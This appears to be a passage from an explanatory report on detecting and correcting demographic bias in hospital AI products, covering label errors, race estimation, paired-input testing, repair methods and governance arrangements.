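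Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, at a hospital that denies artificial lung support to anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model puts similar patients' chance at 0%. The model looks increasingly accurate, and the hospital can't detect the mistake from its outcome data because no such patient receives the treatment. The same problem arises after a cardiac arrest, when doctors withdraw life support from patients who might have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to judge what would have happened to such patients, but the experts may share the pessimism that led to the decision.

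### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Even a complete set of recorded outcomes can be misleading if clinicians miss a disease more often in one group. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, but clinicians diagnose 90 in group A and only 60 in group B. A model trained on the resulting records tends to miss the same patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
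| Recorded cases | 90 | 60 |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 81 | 54 |
| Unrecorded cases that the model flags | 1 | 4 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 81/90 = 90% | 54/60 = 90% |
| True sensitivity | 82/100 = 82% | 58/100 = 58% |

The true gap is 24 percentage points, but the records show none. A better model that also flagged 36 of the 40 group B patients whose disease was not recorded would look worse, because those 36 would count as false alarms. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against health when they studied the cost-based risk score, but an auditor can't make a similar check here because the disease is missing from the records.

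When clinicians test some groups less than others, more outcomes are missing for those groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) notes that developers often count untested patients as healthy. In the paper's analysis and simulations, unequal testing made the trained model less accurate for some groups than others mainly when clinicians undertested the group at higher risk, or when the signs of disease differed between groups. A hospital that then tests only the patients the model flags will add to the imbalance.

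Measured differences in testing are much smaller than the gap in the example. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, complaint and triage score. At the Boston hospital, clinicians ordered blood cultures in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients'. They ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, in 17.2% of White patients' visits and 19.3% of Black patients'. The results at a Michigan hospital were similar. The direction of label bias can therefore differ between two products in the same emergency department. The study can't show which rate was right, because some of the additional tests may have been unnecessary.

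Health organisations can check a sample of outcomes independently of the original decision, for instance with a second reading or by offering a test to every patient for a month. The check must also be unbiased. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews showing that pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A hospital that used oximeter readings to audit a warning system would miss some of the patients the system missed.

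Labels taken from radiology reports have their own errors, since radiologists don't mention everything they see. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) found almost no agreement between such labels for an enlarged heart and experts' readings of the images. Language models now extract labels more accurately, but even small errors matter when a disease is rare. Suppose a language model finds 95% of true cases and wrongly labels 2% of healthy patients as sick, and its errors are unrelated to the product's. If the product's true sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%, its measured sensitivity will be about 83% in a group where 20% have the disease, and 66% in a group where 5% do. The product would seem to miss more cases in the second group, even though it is equally accurate in both. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies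 this kind of distortion by simulation. A hospital can correct for it if clinicians check enough of the labels in each group.

### Race, language and disability

*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's records with what 4,333 parents reported. The recorded race was wrong for as many as one child in five at one health system and one in nine at two others, and it was missing for 2% to 10%. Such errors usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the patients recorded in each of two groups belong to the other, a 10-point gap looks like 6 points, and the hospital needs nearly three times as many cases to detect it. Error rates can be much higher for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified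 as American Indian or Alaska Native.

Asking patients is the best solution, but many organisations have few answers. One Massachusetts insurer had self-reported race for only 19% of its members and estimated the rest, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname $s$ and location $g$ with census data:

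$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(s \mid r)\,P(g \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(s \mid r')\,P(g \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Suppose 20% of an insurer's members are Black and 80% are White, so the odds that a member is Black are 1 to 4. If a member's surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in the member's neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. This calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group.

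The insurer can then assign each member to the likeliest group, or count a member with a 60% probability of being Black as 60% Black and 40% White. Both methods can distort the gap between groups. For example, if all patients have that 60% probability, and a product misses 30% of disease in the Black patients and 20% in the White patients, weighting by probability gives both groups a miss rate of 26%, because every patient counts toward the two groups in the same proportion. Weighting shows a gap only to the extent that miss rates vary with surname or neighbourhood.

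McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, tested these methods on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The difference in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method gave an estimate of 24.1. BISG can predict race well and still give a badly wrong estimate of the gap. Assigning each person to the most likely group can even exaggerate a gap, so a hospital can't assume that the true gap is larger than its estimate.

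The paper's own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That may be reasonable for an X-ray classifier that never receives the name, but it is doubtful for a language model that reads the name, since its output may change as a result. It is also doubtful for a speech recogniser that works differently for Chinese and Indian accents, because BISG counts both groups as Asian.

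BISG also assigns a race to people who never gave one, including some who declined to. Patients may reasonably object, particularly if the estimate enters their record and affects their care. A hospital can reduce the risk by telling patients it does this, keeping the estimates out of the clinical record and reporting only group totals. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) describes a system for LinkedIn with stronger protections, but acknowledges that the statistical distortion remains. Leaving out patients who withhold the information can also hide bias, since Byrd found that a vendor's score was more biased for them.

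Surnames don't reliably indicate a patient's language, and they can't be used to infer disability. Interpreter bookings and requests for adjustments, such as a sign-language interpreter or large print, can supply some of the missing data. They identify only patients who asked for help or received it, so the hospital should also ask about language and disability at registration.

### Notes, summaries and messages

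A note has no single correct version, so someone has to compare it with what the patient said. The hospital should sample notes separately for each group, because a sample of all visits would include few from a small group. One clinician listens to the recording without seeing the note and lists the important facts. A second clinician marks each fact as present, wrong or missing in the note, and marks every statement in the note that the list doesn't support. Because the second clinician doesn't hear the recording, the patient's accent can't influence the marking. The first clinician should understand the patient's dialect well, or the list will have the same omissions as the transcript.

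Such a review can be fairly small, because every note contains many facts. In the earlier scribe example, notes left out an average of 2.8 facts for patients in group A and 3.9 for those in group B. If the standard deviation between notes is 2.5, reviewing about 80 notes from each group gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Published evaluations are a weak guide to how well products perform. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* examined 101 studies and rated none at low risk of bias. Common faults included missing or unclear blinding and poor accounting for failed reports.

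Two clinicians should mark some of the same notes. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If each marks 10% of facts as missing and they agree on 90% of all facts, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. In fact, each confirms just half of the omissions that the other found. The hospital should calculate kappa for each group, since reviewers who disagree more about one group's notes can blur a real gap.

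A language model can grade far more notes than clinicians can. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 24,434 chest CT reports, and its output matched 96.4% of a dataset's existing labels. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 72. These results are encouraging, but deciding whether a report mentions a finding is easier than deciding whether a note leaves out something important. A safety filter also blocked 12 reports, so a hospital should check whether its grader rejects some groups' notes more often.

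The larger danger is that the grader shares the product's weaknesses, because models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the scribe omits about 2.8 items per note in group A and 3.8 in group B. If the grader is also less accurate with group B's way of speaking, it might detect 80% of the omissions in group A but only 55% in group B. It would then report 2.2 omissions per note in group A and 2.1 in group B, hiding the gap. A grader that reads only the transcript can't detect anything that the speech recogniser lost.

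*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and clinicians investigate only the cases where an imaging product gives a different result. This system misses cases where the language model and the imaging product make the same mistake, so clinicians need to review a random sample that includes cases where the two agree.

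The same sample can correct the grader's figures:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's average, all notes} + \left(\text{clinicians' average} - \text{grader's average}\right)_{\text{reviewed notes}}$$

Across all of group B's notes, the grader might find 2.1 omissions per note. If it finds 2.2 on the reviewed notes where clinicians find 4.0, it undercounts by 1.8 per note, and the corrected figure is $2.1 + 1.8 = 3.9$. This method, called prediction-powered inference, still relies on the clinicians being right. It gives a more precise estimate than the clinicians' sample alone only if the grader's counts rise and fall with theirs.

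### Overrides, edits and complaints

Hospitals already collect some signals that are easier to obtain than outcomes or demographic data. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists clinicians' overrides among the things to monitor, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds response times and safety events. All three depend on people's behaviour as well as on the product.

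Doctors' edit rates for an AI scribe's draft notes can differ between patient groups even if the drafts are equally good. Suppose one doctor edits 40% of drafts and another edits 10%, regardless of the patient. If each sees 100 patients, and 80 of the first doctor's patients are in group A while 80 of the second's are in group B, the edit rate is 34% for group A and 16% for group B. Comparing patients of the same doctor removes this effect, but other biases can remain. For example, if visits with an interpreter leave less time for corrections, the worst drafts could get the fewest edits.

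Override rates can mislead in a similar way. Senior clinicians may overrule a product more readily than trainees, and they may see different patients. A low override rate for women with chest pain could mean that the product's ratings are right, or that the nurse would have underrated these patients too.

To complain, patients need to know that the hospital used the product, notice an error and expect someone to listen. A patient who can't read the language of the note is unlikely to notice what it left out. Incident reports come mostly from staff, so their number depends on how busy a ward is and how safe its staff feel reporting mistakes. A ward may have few reports because its staff have stopped filing them.

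These signals are more useful for deciding where to look than for measuring a gap. A sudden rise in edits to one group's notes after a software update is a good reason to have clinicians review a sample of those notes. A single complaint can also reveal a kind of error that the checklist doesn't cover.

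## How can a hospital test a product itself and trace a gap to the base model?

Clinicians' edits and patients' complaints can suggest that a product treats some patients unequally, and a paired-input test can check this directly. The test compares the product's outputs for two versions of the same case, so the hospital needs neither the patient's outcome nor an accurate record of their race or language.

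### Preparing the cases

The hospital starts with a random sample of recent cases of the kind the product handles. Staff copy each case and change one detail in the copy, such as the patient's race, sex, preferred language or insurance. They should leave out cases in which that detail could reasonably affect care. For example, Rickman made male and female versions of care records but left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Insurance can legitimately affect which clinics will accept a patient, but not how urgent their chest pain is. Before the test, the hospital should write down which decisions each detail can legitimately affect.

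The two versions have to match in every other respect. Changing a patient's sex means changing names, titles and pronouns throughout the record, and a careless edit can alter the clinical content. Rickman used Llama 3 to make the changes and kept a pair only if each sentence had the same number of words in both versions, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". After this and other exclusions, 617 of 2,030 records remained, so a hospital should start with several times as many cases as it needs.

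A third version with a harmless edit also helps, because language models can react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than harmless edits had, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. The method can detect real effects, as it did when it found gender bias in models' guesses of people's occupations from biographies.

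### Running the whole product

The hospital should send the cases through the finished product, with its usual prompts, retrieved documents, filters and cut-offs, in a test environment separate from real records. Testing only the base model can miss bias that appears in the product. Wang and colleagues found no sex bias when they tested a model by itself. But when copies of that model discussed cases through a central copy, the first round of discussion changed the gap in scan requests in ten cases, each time in favour of male patients. The bias had disappeared by the final decision, but a product that acted on the earlier answers would have been biased in a way that testing the single model couldn't reveal.

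*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the versions in random order and recording the time of each run. With a random order, a model change halfway through the test affects all versions alike. The request must also be worded identically in every version. In the pilot, the system declined a request about prescribing for the reference patient, so the researchers reworded it for that patient only. They later had to discard two apparent effects of patients' background because the wording had differed too.

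### Counting changes in each direction

Suppose a hospital tests a triage product on male and female versions of 400 notes. The decision on whether the patient needs urgent assessment differs between the versions of 36 notes. In 26 of them the product rates only the man urgent, and in 10 only the woman. If sex made no difference, the changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

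$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(26-10)^2}{26+10} \approx 7.1$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 7.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. An exact calculation, which is safer when there are few changes, gives a p-value of 0.011. The net disadvantage for women is 16 in 400, or 4 per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7.

The number of notes required depends on the share of pairs that change, $d$, and the net effect that the hospital wants to detect, $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

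$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

If 9% of pairs change, the hospital needs about 440 notes to detect a net effect of 4 percentage points and about 1,760 to detect one of 2 percentage points.

### Separating bias from random variation

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should also run some identical notes more than once. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a small Claude model. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was lowest for transfer to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9%), for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A hospital therefore has to measure random variation in its own product, separately for each decision.

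Developers can reduce randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word. This eliminated disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they accessed through an outside provider still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the product normally runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero also examines a configuration that isn't used with patients.

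In the triage example, the decision changed in 9% of pairs. If identical notes also produce different decisions 8% of the time, sex may seem to have almost no effect. But the share of changed decisions is a poor measure of bias. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the product rates the two versions of a note urgent. The chance that the decisions differ is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

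The first term on the right is the average random variation of the two versions, and the swap adds only the square of its effect. If the swap shifts the probability by 4 percentage points in every note, it adds 0.16 points to the share of changed decisions. The share of decisions that change in one direction minus the share that change in the other is more informative, because it shifts by the full 4 points.

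Repeated runs of one note are not independent evidence. Suppose the hospital ran 40 notes ten times each and found the same 26 changes against women and 10 against men. All 36 could come from four notes, three that disadvantage women and one that disadvantages men. A three-to-one split happens easily by chance (p = 0.63), but McNemar's test would still give 7.1 if the hospital counted every run as a separate case. The hospital should first reduce each note to a single result, such as the difference between the shares of runs rated urgent, and then compare notes.

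Running each note several times makes its result more precise, but adding new notes usually helps more. With 8% random variation, running 400 notes once in each version gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. Running 80 notes five times in each version takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the smaller set represents the hospital's patients less well.

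### What a paired-input test can't detect

The test can't reveal errors caused by a patient's dialect or a poor scan, or mistakes the product makes in both versions of a case. To check how a scribe handles accents, the hospital can have actors with different accents read the same consultation aloud. The hospital needs several actors for each accent, because one person's voice could otherwise explain the result.

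For images, the closest equivalent is to compare similar scans from different patients. Bhosale and colleagues matched each chest X-ray to the most similar one that had the same recorded findings but came from a patient in another group, then compared the quality of the generated reports. The matching depends on another model's embeddings, so it may be poor for patients whose scans such models represent badly.

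Changing a stated label tests only whether the model responds to that label. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a model that does not respond to the label may still respond to names, postcodes or the style of the notes.

Opposite effects in different patient groups can also cancel out in the overall result. In Young and Matthews' study, GPT-4.1 Nano seemed to treat women and men almost equally overall. But among patients under 45, it rated the woman less urgent 0.80 times as often as the man, and among those aged 65 and over, it did so 1.68 times as often. Before the test, a hospital should decide which age groups and complaints to examine separately.

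### Finding the layer responsible

Once the test confirms a gap, the hospital can look for the cause by keeping the cases fixed and changing one layer at a time.

| What to change | What to keep the same | Likely cause if the gap changes | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | Prompts, documents and settings | The base model | Vendor |
| Remove the vendor's prompts and documents | Base model and its version | The vendor's adaptation | Vendor, at least to name the version |
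| The site where the product runs | Cases and product version | Local settings or equipment | Another hospital |
| Return to the version before an update | Cases and settings | The update | Vendor, unless the hospital kept the old outputs |
| Templates or cut-offs | Product version | The hospital's own settings | Nobody else |

If the base model has the same gap without the vendor's additions, the product probably inherited it. If only the finished product has the gap, the vendor's additions or the hospital's settings are the more likely cause. A gap that appears only in the base model still matters, because the vendor's additions may be suppressing it and a later update could bring it back.

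Researchers have already used parts of this approach. Rickman gave four base models the same records and length limits, then tested whether the effect of gender depended on the model. Rickman also tested three candidate tools for scoring the summaries' tone, and excluded one because it gave different scores to male and female versions of the original records. A hospital that uses a language model to grade outputs should run the same check. These studies compared models outside routine care, and the full sequence in the table is a proposal for applying their logic to a product in use.

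A test can mislead if it changes the online service as well as the patient's details. Young and Matthews tested whether Gemini responded to a patient's name or to their stated gender. Changing only the gender altered 19.2% of ratings, changing only the name altered 18.5%, and removing both altered 18.0%, but changing both together altered 11.7%. It would be odd for either change alone to have more effect than both together. The more likely explanation is that the researchers ran the first three tests through a different online service from the original cases. With DeepSeek, which they ran through one service throughout, the three figures were between 9.9% and 12.9%, close to the 12.0% for the combined change.

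### When the base model and adaptation interact

The effect of a prompt can depend on the base model, as in Young and Matthews' results for two models and two prompts. The table below shows the net disadvantage for women per 100 pairs, calculated from their figures. A negative number means a disadvantage for men.

| Base model | Plain prompt | Prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
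| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −3.5 |

If the two layers acted separately, the second prompt would have the same effect in both rows. Instead, it increases women's disadvantage by 4.2 points with DeepSeek and lowers it by 4.0 with GPT-4.1 Nano, where men end up worse off. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(8.6-4.4)-(-3.5-0.5) = 8.2$$

Averaged over the two models, the prompt would seem to have almost no effect. But its effect depends so much on the base model that it makes little sense to ask what share of the bias comes from the base model. The vendor should test the combinations of model and prompt it could sell and choose among those. If the difference between the base models had been about the same under both prompts, the base model would have been a clearer cause.

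Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers ran the two models through different services. A hospital would also need many cases to repeat it. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the interaction would be about 5.6 points, so a result of 8.2 points could easily be chance. The hospital would need roughly 1,450 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. A hospital with fewer cases can still compare two complete products, but it should be cautious about explaining why they differ.

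The most useful steps depend on the vendor. A hospital can usually test the finished product and vary its own settings, if its contract allows. It can't replace the base model inside a commercial product, and it can test that model separately only if the vendor names the exact version and the hospital can access it.

### Retesting after every change

The hospital should keep its test cases and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the product, its prompts or its base model. It should store the outputs with the date, version and settings, because the old version may no longer be available when a problem appears. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that companies can update a model without changing its name, so a hospital can't rely on announcements alone.

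Each retest should measure random variation again, because switching from the least variable model in the study to the most variable would increase the share of changed decisions almost tenfold, even if neither model was biased.

To judge an update, the hospital runs the same cases before and after it and compares the net difference between the paired versions. In the triage example, each result has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the change between the two results has a standard error of about 2.1 points. With 400 notes, the hospital could therefore reliably detect a rise of about 6 points in women's disadvantage, but would often miss a rise of 3 points.

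A smaller check can detect unannounced updates. The hospital could rerun 50 unaltered notes every week and compare the decisions with stored ones. With random variation of 8%, about four decisions would differ. Ten or more would differ by chance about once in three years (0.6% of weeks), so that many would be a good reason to run the full test.

If the hospital reuses a fixed set of test cases, a vendor who knows them can adjust the product to pass, and the cases will gradually stop resembling the hospital's current patients. The hospital can keep some cases confidential and add new ones in each round, but it should report results for the old and new cases separately so that a change in the cases isn't mistaken for a change in the product.

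### Cut-offs, recalibration and changes to the input

If a product ranks patients equally well in two groups but misses more disease in one, the hospital can lower the cut-off for that group without changing the base model. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, this narrowed gaps in error rates more reliably than recalibration did.

Much of the harm from lowering one group's cut-off falls on healthy patients in that group, who get more false alarms. For example, a product might detect 80% of disease in group A and 70% in group B, with false alarms in 12% of healthy patients in group B. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering group B's cut-off enough to detect 80% of disease raises its false alarm rate to about 20%. Among 1,000 patients in group B, 50 of whom have the disease, the product then finds five more cases and raises about 72 more false alarms. This trade-off may be acceptable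 if a flag leads to a second look at an X-ray, but much less so if it leads to a biopsy. If staff can follow up only a fixed number of flags, some patients in group A will also miss out on follow-up they would otherwise have had.

Recalibration is more useful when an organisation uses scores to allocate care. If places are limited, correcting scores that were too low for one group moves its patients up the list and pushes others off it, although the new order reflects need better.

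For a product that reads text, the vendor can delete demographic details from each case, or run the case with each version of those details and average the decisions. Either method removes the gap for stated race by design, and in Wang and colleagues' study neither changed the average error by more than 0.04 urgency levels. In the teams of models they tested, fairness instructions failed to remove the gap, and so did deleting race only at the final step.

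Removing details can harm other patients if the details matter clinically. When Young and Matthews removed patients' names, gender and age together, DeepSeek's agreement with the nurses' ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's fell from 0.44 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the results for male and female versions of a case keeps the patient's age but doubles the number of runs.

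### Further training

Fine-tuning can change how the model represents patients, which a new cut-off can't do. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image classifiers. The method first estimates how much each weight contributes to accuracy and to the gap between groups. It then retrains the model so that the weights most responsible for the gap change most. Finally, it resets part of the last layer and retrains that layer.

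The researchers tested the method on skin images from collections they hadn't used in training. The table compares it with fine-tuning on equal numbers from each group and with FairPrune, which deletes weights linked to the gap. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by a combined measure of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Groups and test images | Before repair | Balanced fine-tuning | FairPrune | SWiFT |
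|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.586 / 0.159 | 0.586 / 0.160 | 0.560 / 0.120 | 0.668 / 0.096 |
| Skin tone, DDI | 0.601 / 0.113 | 0.592 / 0.141 | 0.564 / 0.119 | 0.625 / 0.064 |
| Sex, Atlas | 0.788 / 0.031 | 0.788 / 0.022 | 0.691 / 0.018 | 0.789 / 0.010 |

FairPrune narrowed the gap between men and women on Atlas but made the model much worse overall, an example of levelling down. Balanced fine-tuning widened the gap between skin tones on DDI, so adding more images from the underserved group isn't a reliable fix. SWiFT improved both measures in all three tests, but an AUC of 0.668 is still too low for a product that has to recognise melanoma.

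In a test on chest X-rays, SWiFT didn't appear to help one group at another's expense. AUC rose from 0.813 to 0.825 in the worst-served of five age groups and from about 0.885 to 0.893 in the best-served. In a comparison of two age groups, the gap in error rates fell by half with one type of network but only from 0.048 to 0.042 with another, so a vendor would have to test the repair on its own model.

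Much of SWiFT's benefit came from changing the layers that extract features from the image. Retraining only the last layer reduced the gap between skin tones on Fitzpatrick-17k from 0.159 to 0.146 and didn't improve AUC, while the full method reduced the gap to 0.096, with an AUC of 0.668. A vendor that receives only embeddings from a base model can't change the feature-extracting layers. The method also needs thousands of labelled images with each patient's group recorded, about 3,600 for skin tone and 10,000 to 15,000 for the X-rays.

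For models that write X-ray reports, Bhosale and colleagues' FairLLaVA trains a small classifier to guess the patient's race, age and sex from the model's internal representation. It then trains the add-on weights so that the classifier fails but the reports stay accurate. FairLLaVA scored best on 7 of 12 measures that combine performance with fairness. Those measures depend on the units used, so the gaps themselves are more informative. The table shows the gap for each characteristic, with the other two held constant, in percentage points of RadGraph-F1. This score measures how well the findings in a generated report match the radiologist's.

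| Model | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, without this repair | 3.6 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| FairLLaVA, trained on age only | 4.1 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| FairLLaVA, trained on all three | 3.3 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Correcting for age alone narrowed the age gap but widened the race and sex gaps. Training on all three attributes narrowed every gap, though only slightly for race and sex. A hospital that asks a vendor to fix one gap should therefore retest for the others. FairLLaVA also needs demographic labels in its training data, which many clinical datasets record incompletely or unreliably.

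A lighter method leaves the base model's own weights frozen. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, work with models that match images to text. Their system, DualFairVL, produces one embedding for a description of the disease, $z_D$, and another for a description of the patient's group, $z_G$. It removes most of what the two have in common:

$$\hat{z}_D = z_D - \frac{z_G \cdot z_D}{z_G \cdot z_G + \alpha}\, z_G$$

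The constant $\alpha$ limits how much the formula removes, because some of the shared part may be medically useful. The corrected text embedding then guides additional inputs to the image model. With 3.6 million trainable parameters, the system was fairer and more accurate than full fine-tuning across eight medical datasets, including in tests on images from new sources. The vendor still needs internal access to the image model to insert those inputs.

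Language model developers could also train directly on paired cases. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) defines the goal as the same behaviour whenever two prompts differ only in their demographic wording. It explains why standard preference training methods don't enforce this and proposes training objectives that do. Developers would have to exclude cases in which a patient's sex or age should change the answer.

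### Changing the base model, restricting use or withdrawing the product

Replacing the base model is a good option when an alternative has a smaller gap on the same cases. In Young and Matthews' test with the plain prompt, switching from DeepSeek to Gemini would have reduced women's net disadvantage from 4.4 to 1.7 per 100 pairs and raised agreement with the nurses' ratings from 0.54 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 Nano had the smallest disadvantage, at 0.5, but its agreement was only 0.46, so choosing it could have made the ratings less reliable for patients in general. A replacement can also bring new gaps, so the hospital should repeat its tests for every group.

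If nobody can repair the product soon, the hospital can stop using it for the affected patients or withdraw it altogether. The consequences depend on how well clinicians do without it. Suppose the product misses 20% of disease in group A and 30% in group B, while clinicians working without it would miss 25% in both. Stopping its use for group B alone would reduce missed disease in that group, but withdrawing it altogether would also increase missed disease in group A.

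| Decision | Disease missed in group A | Disease missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using it for everyone | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Use it only for group A | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Withdraw it | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

Withdrawing the product closes the gap completely, but compared with restricting its use, it harms group A and doesn't help group B. If clinicians would miss 35% in group B without the product, however, restricting its use would harm group B, and the hospital would do better to keep using it for both groups and have clinicians recheck the group B patients it clears. Restricting use also gives staff more work, which can lengthen the wait for group B even if accuracy improves.

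To choose between these options, the hospital needs to know how clinicians perform without the product. It can have them assess a sample of past cases from each group without seeing the product's output, then compare both the clinicians' and the product's decisions with the confirmed diagnoses.

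## Who must act on the findings, and what does the law require?

The analyst who finds a fairness gap usually doesn't have the authority to restrict or withdraw the product, so a hospital has to decide in advance who may act, on what evidence and how fast. This has become more urgent in the United States because the federal rule that requires many vendors to explain their predictive tools ends on 28 December 2026.

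### An arrangement inside the organisation

The organisation first needs an inventory of its AI products. To deal with inherited bias, the inventory has to name each product's base model and version. When a developer replaces a model, staff can then find every product that depends on it. An entry for an invented triage tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Triage assistant, version 4.2 |
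| Base model | Commercial language model, May 2026 release, named by the vendor in writing |
| Adaptation | Vendor's prompt, plus a search of the hospital's protocols |
| Decision it affects | How soon a nurse sees the patient |
| Main measure and groups | Urgent patients rated non-urgent, by sex and preferred language |
| Tolerated gap | 5 percentage points |
| Owner | Lead nurse, emergency department |
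| Last paired-input test | October 2026, 440 notes |

If the vendor won't name the base model, the entry should read "undisclosed". The hospital should then test that product more often, since it has no other way to learn that the model has changed.

The owner should work in the service that uses the product, because someone there knows what happens to patients after the product gives its output and can arrange for patients to be rechecked. A committee oversees the owners and decides what to buy, which gaps to tolerate and which repairs to make. It needs the power to suspend a product even when the department that bought it objects. The owner should also be able to suspend a product at once, because a committee that meets every quarter may leave a dangerous product running for three months. The owner should then ask the committee to confirm the suspension within, say, two weeks.

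*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) assigns specific decisions to specific leadership functions. Its imperatives are to govern before deploying, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical workflows and make disparities visible. The article is a viewpoint that puts existing frameworks into practice, and it doesn't test whether hospitals that follow the advice end up with smaller disparities.

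In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. In its summary, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris advises that people with technology experience should fill the key roles. According to the trade magazine 24x7, both the guidance and the certification that the Joint Commission has since launched are voluntary.

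Risk tiers determine how much testing each product gets. The top tier should hold products whose output can delay or deny care before a person looks at the case, such as software that clears X-rays or refuses insurance requests. The middle tier is for products that inform a clinician's own decision, and the lowest is for those whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. A product's classification as clinical or administrative is a poor guide to its tier. For example, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted missed appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. It double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

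Written triggers then connect a finding to an action. The deadlines below are only examples.

| Finding | Who acts | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap clearly above the tolerance | Owner | Have clinicians recheck the affected group, and inform the committee | 2 working days |
| An inconclusive result twice in a row | Analyst | Review more cases from the smaller group | Next review |
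| Notice of a new base model | Owner | Rerun the paired-input tests | Before the switch |
| Serious harm that the product may have caused | Any clinician | Suspend that use and file an incident report | Same day |

Without the second row, nobody would have to do anything about an inconclusive result.

A report to the vendor should contain the product version, the dates, the size of the gap with its confidence interval and, where possible, test cases that reproduce the problem without identifying a patient. It should ask for a reply by a set date. If the product is a medical device, US hospitals must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer of any death it may have caused, and the manufacturer of any serious injury it may have caused. A fairness gap on its own triggers neither duty, so most reports of inherited bias will depend on the contract with the vendor.

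Insurers need similar records of what their reviewers overturn. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI hadn't approved (22 of every 38). The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records. The figures aren't broken down by patient group, but an insurer that kept the same records by group could see whose requests the AI wrongly held up.

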